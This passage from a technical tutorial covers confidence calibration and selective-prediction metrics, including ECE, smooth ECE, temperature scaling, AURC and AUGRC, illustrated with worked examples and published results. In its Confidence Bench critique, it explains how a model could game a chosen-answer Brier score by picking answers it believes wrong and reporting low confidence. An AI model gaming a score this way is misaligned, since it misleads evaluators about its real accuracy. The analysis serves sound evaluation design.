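ECE is also too high in small samples. Each gap enters as an absolute value, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to 20 answers, the average gap between 80% and their observed accuracy is about 0.07. With 2,000 answers, it is about 0.007. If 200 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is roughly 0.07, so an ECE of 0.05 on a test of that size is not evidence of miscalibration.

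Imbalanced data cause the opposite problem. If 10% of comments are toxic, a program that labels every comment "not toxic" with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, like classifier C. Tran and colleagues left their toxicity datasets out of the ECE results for this reason. The Brier score still separates this program from better ones. The program scores 0.09, and any calibrated model that can tell some toxic comments from the rest scores lower.

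### Smoothing instead of binning

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with a moving average. For each point *t* between 0 and 1, it averages the errors *y* − *p* over all the answers, giving the most weight to those with confidence close to *t*. Errors in opposite directions at nearly the same confidence cancel. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages, weighting each by how many answers lie near *t*.

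The method sets the width of the moving average, σ, from the data, so it isn't an arbitrary choice like the number of bins. It uses the width at which the error equals the width itself. There is exactly one such width, because a wider average never gives a larger error, and a short search finds it. For the 100 answers near 0.5, smooth ECE is about 0.02, a much more sensible figure than 0 or 0.501.

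Błasiok and Nakkiran also proved that smooth ECE always lies between *d*/2 and 2√*d*, where *d* is the model's distance from calibration, the average amount by which its probabilities would have to change to make it perfectly calibrated. These bounds rule out a near-zero smooth ECE for a badly calibrated model and a large one for a model that needs only a tiny adjustment.

Their software adds an interval from bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the answers. Evaluators need to name the exact method, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses the name smooth ECE for a different metric, which has a fixed width of 0.01.

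Bins are still reasonable when a forecaster uses only a few values. Błasiok and Nakkiran give the example of Finnish rain forecasts issued in steps of 10%. Language models that state their confidence in round numbers are similar, and an evaluator can give each common value its own bin.

Smoothing doesn't solve the problem of classifier C, whose smooth ECE is still 0. *Smooth ECE* also doesn't plot sharpness. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that leaving sharpness out made it hard to compare two methods of correcting probabilities, and recommended plotting it together with calibration. Reporting the Brier score next to either kind of ECE serves much the same purpose.

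### Temperature scaling

When the evaluator finds that a model is overconfident, a developer can often correct it without retraining. Guo and colleagues popularized the simplest method in 2017. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number *T* before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

A *T* above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and a *T* below 1 concentrates them. With *T* = 2, the photograph's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The developer chooses the *T* with the lowest log loss on labelled validation data separate from the test set. Changing *T* never changes the top class, so accuracy stays the same.

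If classifier A chooses between two classes, a temperature of 2.09 turns its 99% into 90%. Its Brier score falls from 0.0981 to 0.0900 and its log loss from 0.470 to 0.325, matching C's scores. This helps anyone who acts on the probabilities, but they still don't show which of A's answers are wrong. Temperature scaling never changes how answers rank by confidence when there are two classes, though it can swap some of them when there are more, usually as a side effect.

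Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers:

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| 20 News (news articles) | DAN 3 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (news articles) | DAN 3 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated, so there was little to correct. More flexible corrections often did worse than adjusting a single number. Matrix scaling, which fits a full table of weights to the logits, raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 16.53% to 25.49%. With 100 classes, that table has 10,000 weights, far too many to fit on the 5,000 validation images. The success of the single-number correction suggests that these networks were overconfident in a fairly uniform way.

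Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident because they are trained to minimize log loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence. On CIFAR-100, test error continued to fall from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by test log loss. Deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause.

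That pattern with size did not hold for the large pretrained models of 2022. Tran and colleagues found that the calibration error of their vision models fell as the models grew, and fell further with a larger pretraining dataset. On familiar images, average ECE was below 2.5%, and Plex had roughly half the error of the unmodified model. Overfitting is probably harder when a model is pretrained on billions of images. A developer therefore can't infer a model's calibration from its size and has to measure it.

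When a language model's confidence is available only as text, the developer has no logits to divide, but can convert the stated probability *p* to ln(p/(1 − p)), multiply by one fitted number, add another, and convert back. This is Platt scaling, the older method from which Guo and colleagues derived theirs. Stated values of 0% and 100% need a small adjustment first, because their converted values are infinite. Both corrections assume that later inputs resemble the validation data, and may fail if they don't.

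### When human labellers disagree

So far, each input has had one correct label. Suppose instead that 60% of human labellers call an animal a dog and 40% call it a wolf, and the test set records the majority label, dog. A model that gives dog a probability of 60% has a log loss of 0.51, and a model that gives it 99% has a log loss of 0.01. If the goal is to represent the disagreement, scoring against the majority label gives the worse model the better score.

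An evaluator who has the individual votes can compare the two distributions directly with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ h_k ln(h_k / p_k),

where h_k is the share of labellers who chose class *k* and p_k is the model's probability. It is zero only when the two distributions match. The 60% model scores 0, and the 99% model scores 0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01) = 1.18. The formula comes directly from log loss: KL divergence is the amount by which a model's expected log loss, over labels drawn at random from the human votes, exceeds the lowest possible value.

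Tran and colleagues used two datasets for this test. CIFAR-10H adds an average of more than 50 crowd-sourced labels to each test image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their models were already more than 99% accurate on the original labels, which left little room for improvement, so the team also built ImageNet ReaL-H by turning the individual ratings from an earlier relabelling of ImageNet into a distribution for each image.

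Some ImageNet images have no human ratings, because the earlier project skipped images for which a set of machine-learning models all predicted the original label. Tran and colleagues assumed that people would agree completely on these images. That is probably right for most easy pictures, but it means the "human" distribution for these images is based on agreement among models. The score therefore penalizes the tested model for giving any probability to other labels, even where people might have disagreed.

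Models with a heteroscedastic last layer, which is designed for uncertain labels, beat the unmodified model on this test. On ImageNet ReaL-H, only a deep ensemble that used more computation did better than Plex, but Plex did less well on CIFAR-10H. The layer seems to help, but its variants have no clear ranking.

KL divergence has practical limits too. With 50 votes, an observed share near one half has a standard error of about 0.07, so a perfect match isn't a realistic target. The score is also infinite if a model gives zero probability to a class that even one labeller chose. Human disagreement is sometimes the wrong target. People may split evenly on a blurred photograph of an animal that an expert could identify at once, and a model that identifies the animal would be more useful than one that copies the split.

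### Reading a Brier-score benchmark for language models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, applied the Brier score to 15 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their benchmark has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question has four options. The prompt asked for one answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that it was right, and explained that 25 means random guessing. Each model answered all the questions three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

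Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five models did worse. The table shows ten of the sixteen participants. Its fourth column is the base uncertainty, a(1 − a), where a is the participant's accuracy.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Base uncertainty | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
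| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
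| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues read a lower Brier score as better calibration. But the score also rewards accuracy and resolution, and the table contains a clear counterexample. Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a worse ECE. The same problem affects their finding that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, since the larger models were generally more accurate as well.

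The two leading models have the same Brier score, 0.103, for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly, so it started from a lower base uncertainty, and its confidence scores improved on that by only 0.040. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its base by 0.079. The human tester had the largest improvement, 0.103. Opus also had a better smooth ECE than Gemini, 0.059 compared with 0.115. These differences, rather than the tied Brier scores, make plausible the claim that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

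Random guessing is a harder baseline to beat than it sounds. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.24. A random guesser is right far less often but gets a better score, because its errors are so predictable. Five models scored worse than guessing, so it helps to also compare each one with the score it would get by always reporting its own accuracy. By that measure, the confidence scores from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were somewhat informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched the baseline, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly worse, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far worse.

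Small differences in the ranking mean little. The standard deviations across runs were 0.006 for Opus 4.6 and 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so their lead of 0.002 over a single human tester is well below the variation between runs. All three runs used the same 200 questions, so the deviations don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. For a model that is right 76% of the time, that uncertainty alone gives a standard error of about three percentage points in accuracy.

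Refusals also complicate the scores. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in 18.7% of its replies. Across models, many refusals were over quoting copyrighted books. The stated method counts a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, yet the results list only 488 of Nano's 600 replies. If Nano's score of 0.133 leaves out the refusals, adding them at 0.1875 each would raise it to about 0.143. An evaluation that lets models decline to answer should set the score for a refusal in advance.

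Scoring only the chosen answer causes a deeper problem. The Brier score is proper for the confidence a model reports in its chosen option, but not for the choice itself, so a model can get a better expected score by choosing an option it thinks is less likely. If it honestly reports a confidence of *q*, its expected score is q(1 − q), which is lowest (best) when *q* is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives the four options 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Choosing the likeliest option has an expected score of 0.24, and choosing one of the others has 0.16. If the model can completely rule out an option on every question, it can choose that option, report 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0 while answering every question wrong.

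The tested models showed no sign of doing this. The prompt didn't mention the scoring rule, and their accuracies of 55% to 83% are far above the 25% expected from guessing. But a developer who trained a model on this score could teach it to choose wrong answers.

The evaluator can remove the problem by asking for a probability for each of the four options and applying Brier's original sum over classes. If a model reports its actual beliefs q_k, its expected score is 1 − Σ q_k², which is 0.72 for the beliefs above and 0.75 for equal probabilities on all four options. The better-informed model now gets the better score. The evaluator can also measure accuracy from the same reply by taking the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

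## Measuring selective prediction

If a model can abstain, its wrong answers should have lower confidence than its right ones. The operator can then remove most of the errors by withholding the least confident answers, even if the confidence scores are not accurate probabilities. The Brier score and log loss depend on both this ordering and calibration, so evaluators of selective prediction use separate measures.

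The operator sets a threshold and accepts every answer whose confidence reaches it. Coverage is the share of inputs with an accepted answer. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers:

coverage = accepted answers / all inputs

selective risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. Classifiers that can reject inputs go back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) provides the modern formal treatment.

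### Ten ranked answers

Two hypothetical models, D and E, each answer ten questions and get two wrong. If we rank each model's answers from most to least confident, D's errors are at ranks 9 and 10, and E's are at ranks 3 and 10. The table shows selective risk as the operator accepts more answers. It also shows generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by all ten questions instead of by the number of accepted answers.

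| Answers accepted | D: selective risk | D: generalized risk | E: selective risk | E: generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.2 |

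An evaluator who knows how the system will be used can read one number from the curve. If specialists have time to review 20% of the cases, the relevant number is the selective risk at 80% coverage, which is 0 for D and 12.5% for E. If at most 5% of the system's answers may be wrong, it is the highest coverage that meets this limit, which is 80% for D and 20% for E. At 90% coverage the two models have the same selective risk, so reporting only that point would hide the difference between them. A threshold that meets a risk limit on test data may not meet it on new inputs, and guaranteeing that it will takes further statistical work.

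Models that give many answers the same confidence have fewer points on their curves. Classifiers A and C from the first section have one point each, and B has two.

### Summaries of the whole curve

Researchers who develop confidence scores often don't know what coverage a future user will choose, so they summarize the whole curve in one number. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which Geifman and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. For D it is (0.111 + 0.200)/10 = 0.031, and for E it is 0.153.

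AURC depends on both accuracy and the order of the answers. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC the same answers would have in the best possible order, with every error at the bottom. Normalized AURC rescales the result so that the best order scores 0 and a random order scores 1 on average.

Another option is AUROC for failures, which Kim and Kang used to compare confidence signals. Each model has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. D gives the right answer higher confidence in all 16 pairs and E does in 10, so their AUROCs are 1 and 0.625. Tran and colleagues call this measure calibration AUROC, although it depends only on the order of the confidences and wouldn't change if they were all halved.

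*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). If we start from a risk of 0 at zero coverage and join the points with straight lines, the area is 0.02 for D and 0.08 for E.

A third model, F, helps to show how these measures differ. It also gets two of ten answers wrong, at ranks 6 and 7.

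| Measure | D (errors at 9, 10) | E (errors at 3, 10) | F (errors at 6, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| AURC | 0.031 | 0.153 | 0.112 |
| Excess AURC | 0 | 0.122 | 0.081 |
| Normalized AURC | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| AUROC for failures | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| AUGRC | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

D is the best model at every coverage where the models differ. F is better than E for an operator who accepts half the answers, but E is better for one who accepts 80%. F has a better AURC than E, while the two have equal AUROC and AUGRC.

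### Why Traub and colleagues want to replace AURC

Traub and colleagues agree that selective risk is the right measure once the operator has chosen a threshold, because it is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, but they object to averaging it over thresholds. Selective risk leaves rejected inputs out of its denominator, so a single error among the first few accepted answers produces a very high risk, as E's third answer does. They argue that a general comparison should instead use the probability that an input is both accepted and answered wrongly, an event they call a silent failure. AUGRC is the average rate of silent failures over all coverages.

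They set out five requirements for any measure that summarizes all thresholds:

| Requirement | Meaning | Measures that fail it, in their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The measure depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the order of its confidence scores | AUROC for failures |
| Monotonicity | Improving either of these, with the other fixed, always improves the measure | AURC and its excess and normalized versions, AUROC for failures, Brier score, log loss |
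| Ranking interpretability | The quality of the order depends on how many swaps separate it from the best order | AURC and its excess and normalized versions |
| Flexible confidence scores | The measure works with any score, including one from outside the classifier | Brier score, log loss |
| Flexible errors | The measure works with losses other than right or wrong, such as the overlap scores for outlining organs in a scan | AUROC for failures, excess AURC, Brier score, log loss |

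The Plex results show why the first requirement matters. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the small Plex model had an AUROC for failures of 93.6% and the large one only 89.2%. But AUROC doesn't depend on how many errors there are to detect. If the small model were right 97% of the time and the large one 99%, their AUGRCs would be about 0.0023 and 0.0011, and the large model would be clearly better.

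For answers that are simply right or wrong, AUGRC has an exact formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2,

where acc is the accuracy over all inputs. To see why, draw two answers at random and use the confidence of the second as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first answer is wrong and has higher confidence than the second. If the second answer is right, this happens with probability (1 − acc) · acc · (1 − AUROC). If both are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², the first has the higher confidence half the time. For E, the formula gives 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04/2 = 0.08, as before.

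With a perfect order, only the second term of the formula remains. With a random order, AUGRC is (1 − acc)/2, which is 0.10 for a model with 80% accuracy, so E's 0.08 is only slightly better than random. Classifiers A and C, each with 90% accuracy and no useful order, score 0.05, and B scores 0.018. Traub and colleagues also use the formula to prove monotonicity by showing that its derivatives with respect to accuracy and AUROC are both negative.

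AURC lacks this property. For example, suppose two models each answer 20 questions. The first makes two errors, at confidence ranks 1 and 20, and the second makes three, at ranks 9, 10 and 12. The second has lower accuracy (85% against 90%) and a slightly lower AUROC (0.49 against 0.50), but its AURC is much better, 0.111 against 0.182. The first model's most confident answer is wrong, and this one error accounts for nearly all of its AURC. The first model has the better AUGRC, 0.050 against 0.076.

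Traub and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on real data. On CIFAR-10, they compared a score from DeepGamblers, which trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain, with the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. The DeepGamblers model had higher accuracy and ordered its answers better, but the dropout model had the better AURC. This was mainly because the DeepGamblers model made a few very confident errors. Four of its 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, at coverages up to about 27%. Both models made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly reflect mistakes in the test set.

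Their main experiment ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both measures. The top three scores differed between the measures on five of the six datasets. To check that this wasn't chance, they repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set and found that the order under each measure was stable. On the CIFAR-10 test set, DeepGamblers moved from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC. The choice of measure therefore affects which method a researcher would recommend. The experiment can't show which measure is right, because that depends on how users will set their thresholds.

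### The case for keeping AURC

Very confident errors matter most to an operator who will accept few answers. In the example with 20 questions, an operator who accepts the eight most confident answers gets one error from the first model and none from the second. This operator should prefer the second model, which has the better AURC despite its lower overall accuracy. A user who assumes that the most confident answers need no checking has a similar reason to give extra weight to errors in those answers.

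Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the exact size of this weight in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. AURC is an average loss in which each answer has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with lower or equal confidence. AUGRC has a similar form, with the weight G.

| Share of answers with lower confidence (G) | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
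|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

The AURC weights average 1, so Zhou and colleagues describe AURC as the ordinary error rate reweighted towards confident answers. An error near the top of the confidence ranking counts about ten times as much as one in the middle under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC. Because the weights depend only on rank, developers can use AURC directly as a training loss. Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuning with it worked across several datasets and architectures.

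AURC therefore suits a system that will run at low coverage, as long as someone has checked the labels of its most confident errors. AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods whose future coverage is unknown, because a few bad labels can't dominate it. When the likely coverages are known, reporting selective risk at those coverages is better. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant. A report of either area should include the curve and the accuracy, since very different curves can have the same area.

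Excess AURC is harder to defend. It is meant to remove the effect of accuracy and measure only the quality of the order, but Traub and colleagues cite several studies showing that accuracy still affects it. Subtracting the best possible AUGRC from the measured AUGRC leaves (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc), which also depends on accuracy. Dividing by acc · (1 − acc) leaves 1 − AUROC, so an evaluator who wants to measure only the order can report AUROC instead.

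### Estimating the area from a finite test

The usual AURC estimates the value for the whole population of inputs. Zhou and colleagues note that most studies use it without checking how good the estimate is on a small test set. They prove that it is generally biased in finite samples but converges to the population value as the test set grows.

Their version of the usual estimate ranks the *n* answers from least to most confident and gives the answer at rank *r* the weight H_n − H_{n−r}, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The answers only have to be sorted once, so the calculation is fast even for large test sets. They also studied a simpler weight, −ln(1 − r/(n + 1)), which always gives a lower estimate when there are errors. For E, the first formula gives 0.153 and the second gives 0.139. The difference disappears as *n* grows.

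Test size affects AURC even when the ranking is perfect. A model with 20% errors, all ranked last, has an AURC of 0.031 on ten answers, 0.022 on 100 and about 0.021 on a very large test. Its AUGRC is 0.02 at each size if we start the curve at zero coverage and join the points with straight lines. Averaging the generalized risks in the table over the ten answers gives 0.03 instead, so AUGRC also depends on how the area is calculated.

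Software can also define AURC differently. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, joined the points with straight lines from the first accepted answer to full coverage, then divided the area under them by the width of that range. This method would give 0.023 for D and 0.159 for E, instead of 0.031 and 0.153. Comparisons within one study are safe if AURC is calculated the same way for every model, but AURCs from different papers may not be comparable.

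### Better ordering with worse calibration

Albzour and Lam studied a case in which ordering and calibration moved in opposite directions. They trained two small image models to classify 917 pictures of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, and compared the better model with an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of both. In each of five rounds, they trained on four fifths of the pictures and tested on the rest, reserving part of the training data for temperature scaling.

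| Measure | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| AURC, average of five rounds | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| AURC, all predictions pooled | 0.0072 | 0.0020 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells called normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells called abnormal | 21 | 11 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the ensemble halved the average AURC and lowered it in all five rounds. Its calibration was worse in four of the five. Averaging can cause both effects. As with the coyote in the second section, it lowers confidence when the models disagree, so an error made by only one model ranks lower. But it also lowers confidence in many correct answers, and these models were already underconfident before temperature scaling.

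The most striking difference in the table, in coverage before the first error, is also the least stable. The ensemble answered about 668 cells before making a mistake, and the single model about 168. Each figure depends on one picture, the model's most confident error, so one wrong label could change it greatly. Pooling the predictions could also mislead, because confidence scores from models with different fitted temperatures aren't fully comparable. It would make the ensemble's reduction in AURC look like 72% instead of 52%.

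AURC also counts every error equally, as AUGRC does when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The ensemble made 25 errors and the single model 31, but the ensemble missed four more abnormal cells. If every picture needs an answer, the single model is the better choice whenever a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, as it usually is in screening. An evaluator can account for this by weighting each type of error by its harm when calculating risk. Albzour and Lam recommend such a measure but didn't compute one. Their data also contained nearly three abnormal cells for every normal one, while most samples in real screening are normal, so neither model's coverage figures are likely to hold in a clinic.

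### Sending doubtful cases to an oracle

When a model abstains, a person often takes over. Tran and colleagues found no standard measure of selective prediction when they tested Plex, so they used two. The first, from a 2021 study by Kivlichan and colleagues, scores the combined answers of the model and a human reviewer. The model sends its least certain cases, up to a fixed limit, to an oracle that stands in for the reviewer and always gives the right answer.

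Oracle collaborative accuracy is the simplest version. If D and E can each refer one of their ten questions, both refer the one at rank 10 and reach 90%. With two referrals, D reaches 100%, while E stays at 90% because its remaining error is at rank 3. Unlike selective risk, this measure keeps every input in the denominator, so it reflects the error rate of the whole service.

For images, Tran and colleagues reported the AUROC version with a budget of 0.5% of predictions:

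| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plex, small | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| Plex, medium | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Plex, large | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

Tran and colleagues concluded that deferring a small fraction of cases allows much lower error rates, but the table is weak evidence for this. With a budget of 0.5%, the oracle can correct at most 250 of ImageNet's 50,000 test answers, so accuracy can rise by at most half a percentage point. The scores also stayed the same when the team raised the budget to 1%, 2% and 5%, which they interpreted as the best the models could do with an oracle. A measure that doesn't change when reviewers handle ten times as many cases can't help an operator decide how many reviewers to hire, so collaborative accuracy at several budgets would be more useful.

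For text, the team ranked models by their collaboration scores. Larger models almost always did better, including on shifted data and rare groups. The uncertainty method mattered even more than size. Monte Carlo dropout and Plex were both better on average than the unmodified model. Among small models, however, Plex was often the worst option, and the unmodified model was best at identifying what a customer was asking for.

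Assuming an oracle is also optimistic, because the cases that are hardest for a model may be hard for people too, and tired reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers are right on 90% of the cases they receive, D's expected accuracy with two referrals is 98% instead of 100%. Measuring reviewers' accuracy on the referred cases gives a more realistic figure.

### When rejecting more scans lowers accuracy

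The second measure in the Plex study was the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. It is the risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of risk and rejection in place of coverage, so the area under it is essentially 1 − AURC. Tran and colleagues drew these curves for the retinal scans, using entropy to decide which scans to reject first.

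They tested two kinds of change. In the country shift, which is the change of patients and equipment described in the first section, they trained models on scans from the United States and tested them on scans from India. In the severity shift, the test scans showed more serious disease than any in the training data. The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for large models, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

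| Test data | Plex | Unmodified model | Heteroscedastic last layer | Gaussian process last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country shift, familiar scans | 96.3% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Country shift, new scans | 90.4% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Severity shift, familiar scans | 95.4% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Severity shift, new scans | 96.9% | 94.4% | 96.9% | 93.6% |

Plex beat the unmodified model in three of the four tests, but the heteroscedastic layer alone matched or beat Plex in all four. Plex's ensembling seems to have added nothing to selective prediction for these scans.

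The areas hide a more serious problem. On the new scans from India, the accuracy of every model in the comparison fell beyond certain rejection rates, instead of rising steadily as the model rejected more scans. The team did not see this pattern on familiar scans or under the severity shift.

Accuracy falls when the model is more accurate on the next scans to be rejected than on the scans that remain. Suppose a model has 400 scans left and is right on 368 of them, or 92%. The operator tightens the threshold and rejects the 100 least confident predictions, 96 of which are right. The model is right on 272 of the remaining 300, so accuracy drops to 90.7%. The hospital would pay for 100 extra reviews and get a higher error rate on the scans that no doctor checks. E's selective risk also rises, from 11% to 33%, as the operator goes from nine accepted answers to three.

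Tran and colleagues explain that the models were underconfident about some correct answers and overconfident about some mistakes. If a model's confidence scores were perfectly calibrated on the new scans, the accuracy of the accepted answers would equal their average confidence, which can only rise as the threshold rises. A falling accuracy curve therefore means that the scores are miscalibrated in a way that puts answers in the wrong order. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence because no correction that keeps the order of the scores, such as subtracting ten points from each, can fix it. The operator needs a different score or a model trained on data from the new hospital.

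Few scans remain at very high rejection rates, so a dip there can be due to chance. An evaluator should add error bars and check whether the dip persists over a range of coverages. The dip is easy to see in the curve but can't be detected from the area under it, 90.4%, alone.

As with plain accuracy, the best system changed between the familiar scans and the new ones. The team repeated the country-shift test, measuring AUROC on the diagnoses that remained after rejection and averaging it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. On familiar scans, the ensemble trained from scratch led with 95.0%, compared with 92.7% for Plex pretrained on JFT, Google's web image collection. On the scans from India, the ensemble fell to 77.9% and Plex to 84.8%. The team had chosen its training settings by selective accuracy on familiar scans, as a hospital without foreign data would have to do.

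### Who gets the abstentions

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2021) found that abstention raised average accuracy on five image and text datasets but often widened existing accuracy gaps between groups. In some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more, even though average accuracy rose. The problem was greatest when models relied on spuriously correlated features, which usually accompany a label without determining it, such as a background that appears behind most animals of one species.

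A worked example shows how this can happen. A model answers 1,000 inputs, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one, and the operator rejects the 200 least confident answers:

| | Large group | Small group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before abstention | 855 of 900 (95.0%) | 70 of 100 (70.0%) | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) |
| Rejected right answers | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Rejected wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
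| Right after abstention | 735 of 740 (99.3%) | 40 of 60 (66.7%) | 775 of 800 (96.9%) |

The overall error rate falls from 7.5% to 3.1%, so the average curve looks good, but the gap in error rate between the groups grows from 25 to 33 percentage points. The model assigns low confidence to most of its errors in the large group and high confidence to most of its errors in the small one. It also answers less often for the small group, 60% of the time compared with 82% for the large group.

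To detect this, the evaluator has to apply the same threshold to every group and report each group's coverage and selective risk. Setting coverage to 80% separately in each group would hide the difference in how often people get an answer. The evaluator also needs enough data from small groups. With only 60 accepted answers, an accuracy of 66.7% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the fall from 70% in this example would not be convincing evidence by itself.

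A better threshold can't make up for a model that is confidently wrong about one group. Jones and colleagues instead trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, by giving extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. Abstention then improved these models' accuracy in every group.

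## Setting a threshold that keeps errors below a target

The curves and areas in the previous section compare models over many thresholds, but an operator has to choose a single threshold. The operator can base this choice on how heavily to penalize an abstention or on the highest error rate that users will accept.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs *c*. If an answer is right with probability *p*, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, while abstaining costs *c*. The operator should therefore answer when

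1 − p ≤ c

and abstain otherwise. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. It picks the cheaper option for every input, so no other way of choosing when to abstain has a lower expected cost.

In the first section's points system, an error is 6 points worse than a right answer and an abstention is 1 point worse, so c = 1/6. The operator should accept answers with at least an 83% chance of being right. This includes classifier B's answers with a 98% chance but not those with a 58% chance.

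The rule doesn't need exact probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 doesn't matter, because both are above 0.8. But an error that moves a probability across the cutoff changes the decision. If c = 0.05, the rule accepts every prediction from the overconfident classifier A, for an average loss of 0.10, while abstaining on every input would give a loss of 0.05.

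*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help if a model is overconfident about wolves but not about dogs, although the operator needs enough labelled data to set each one.

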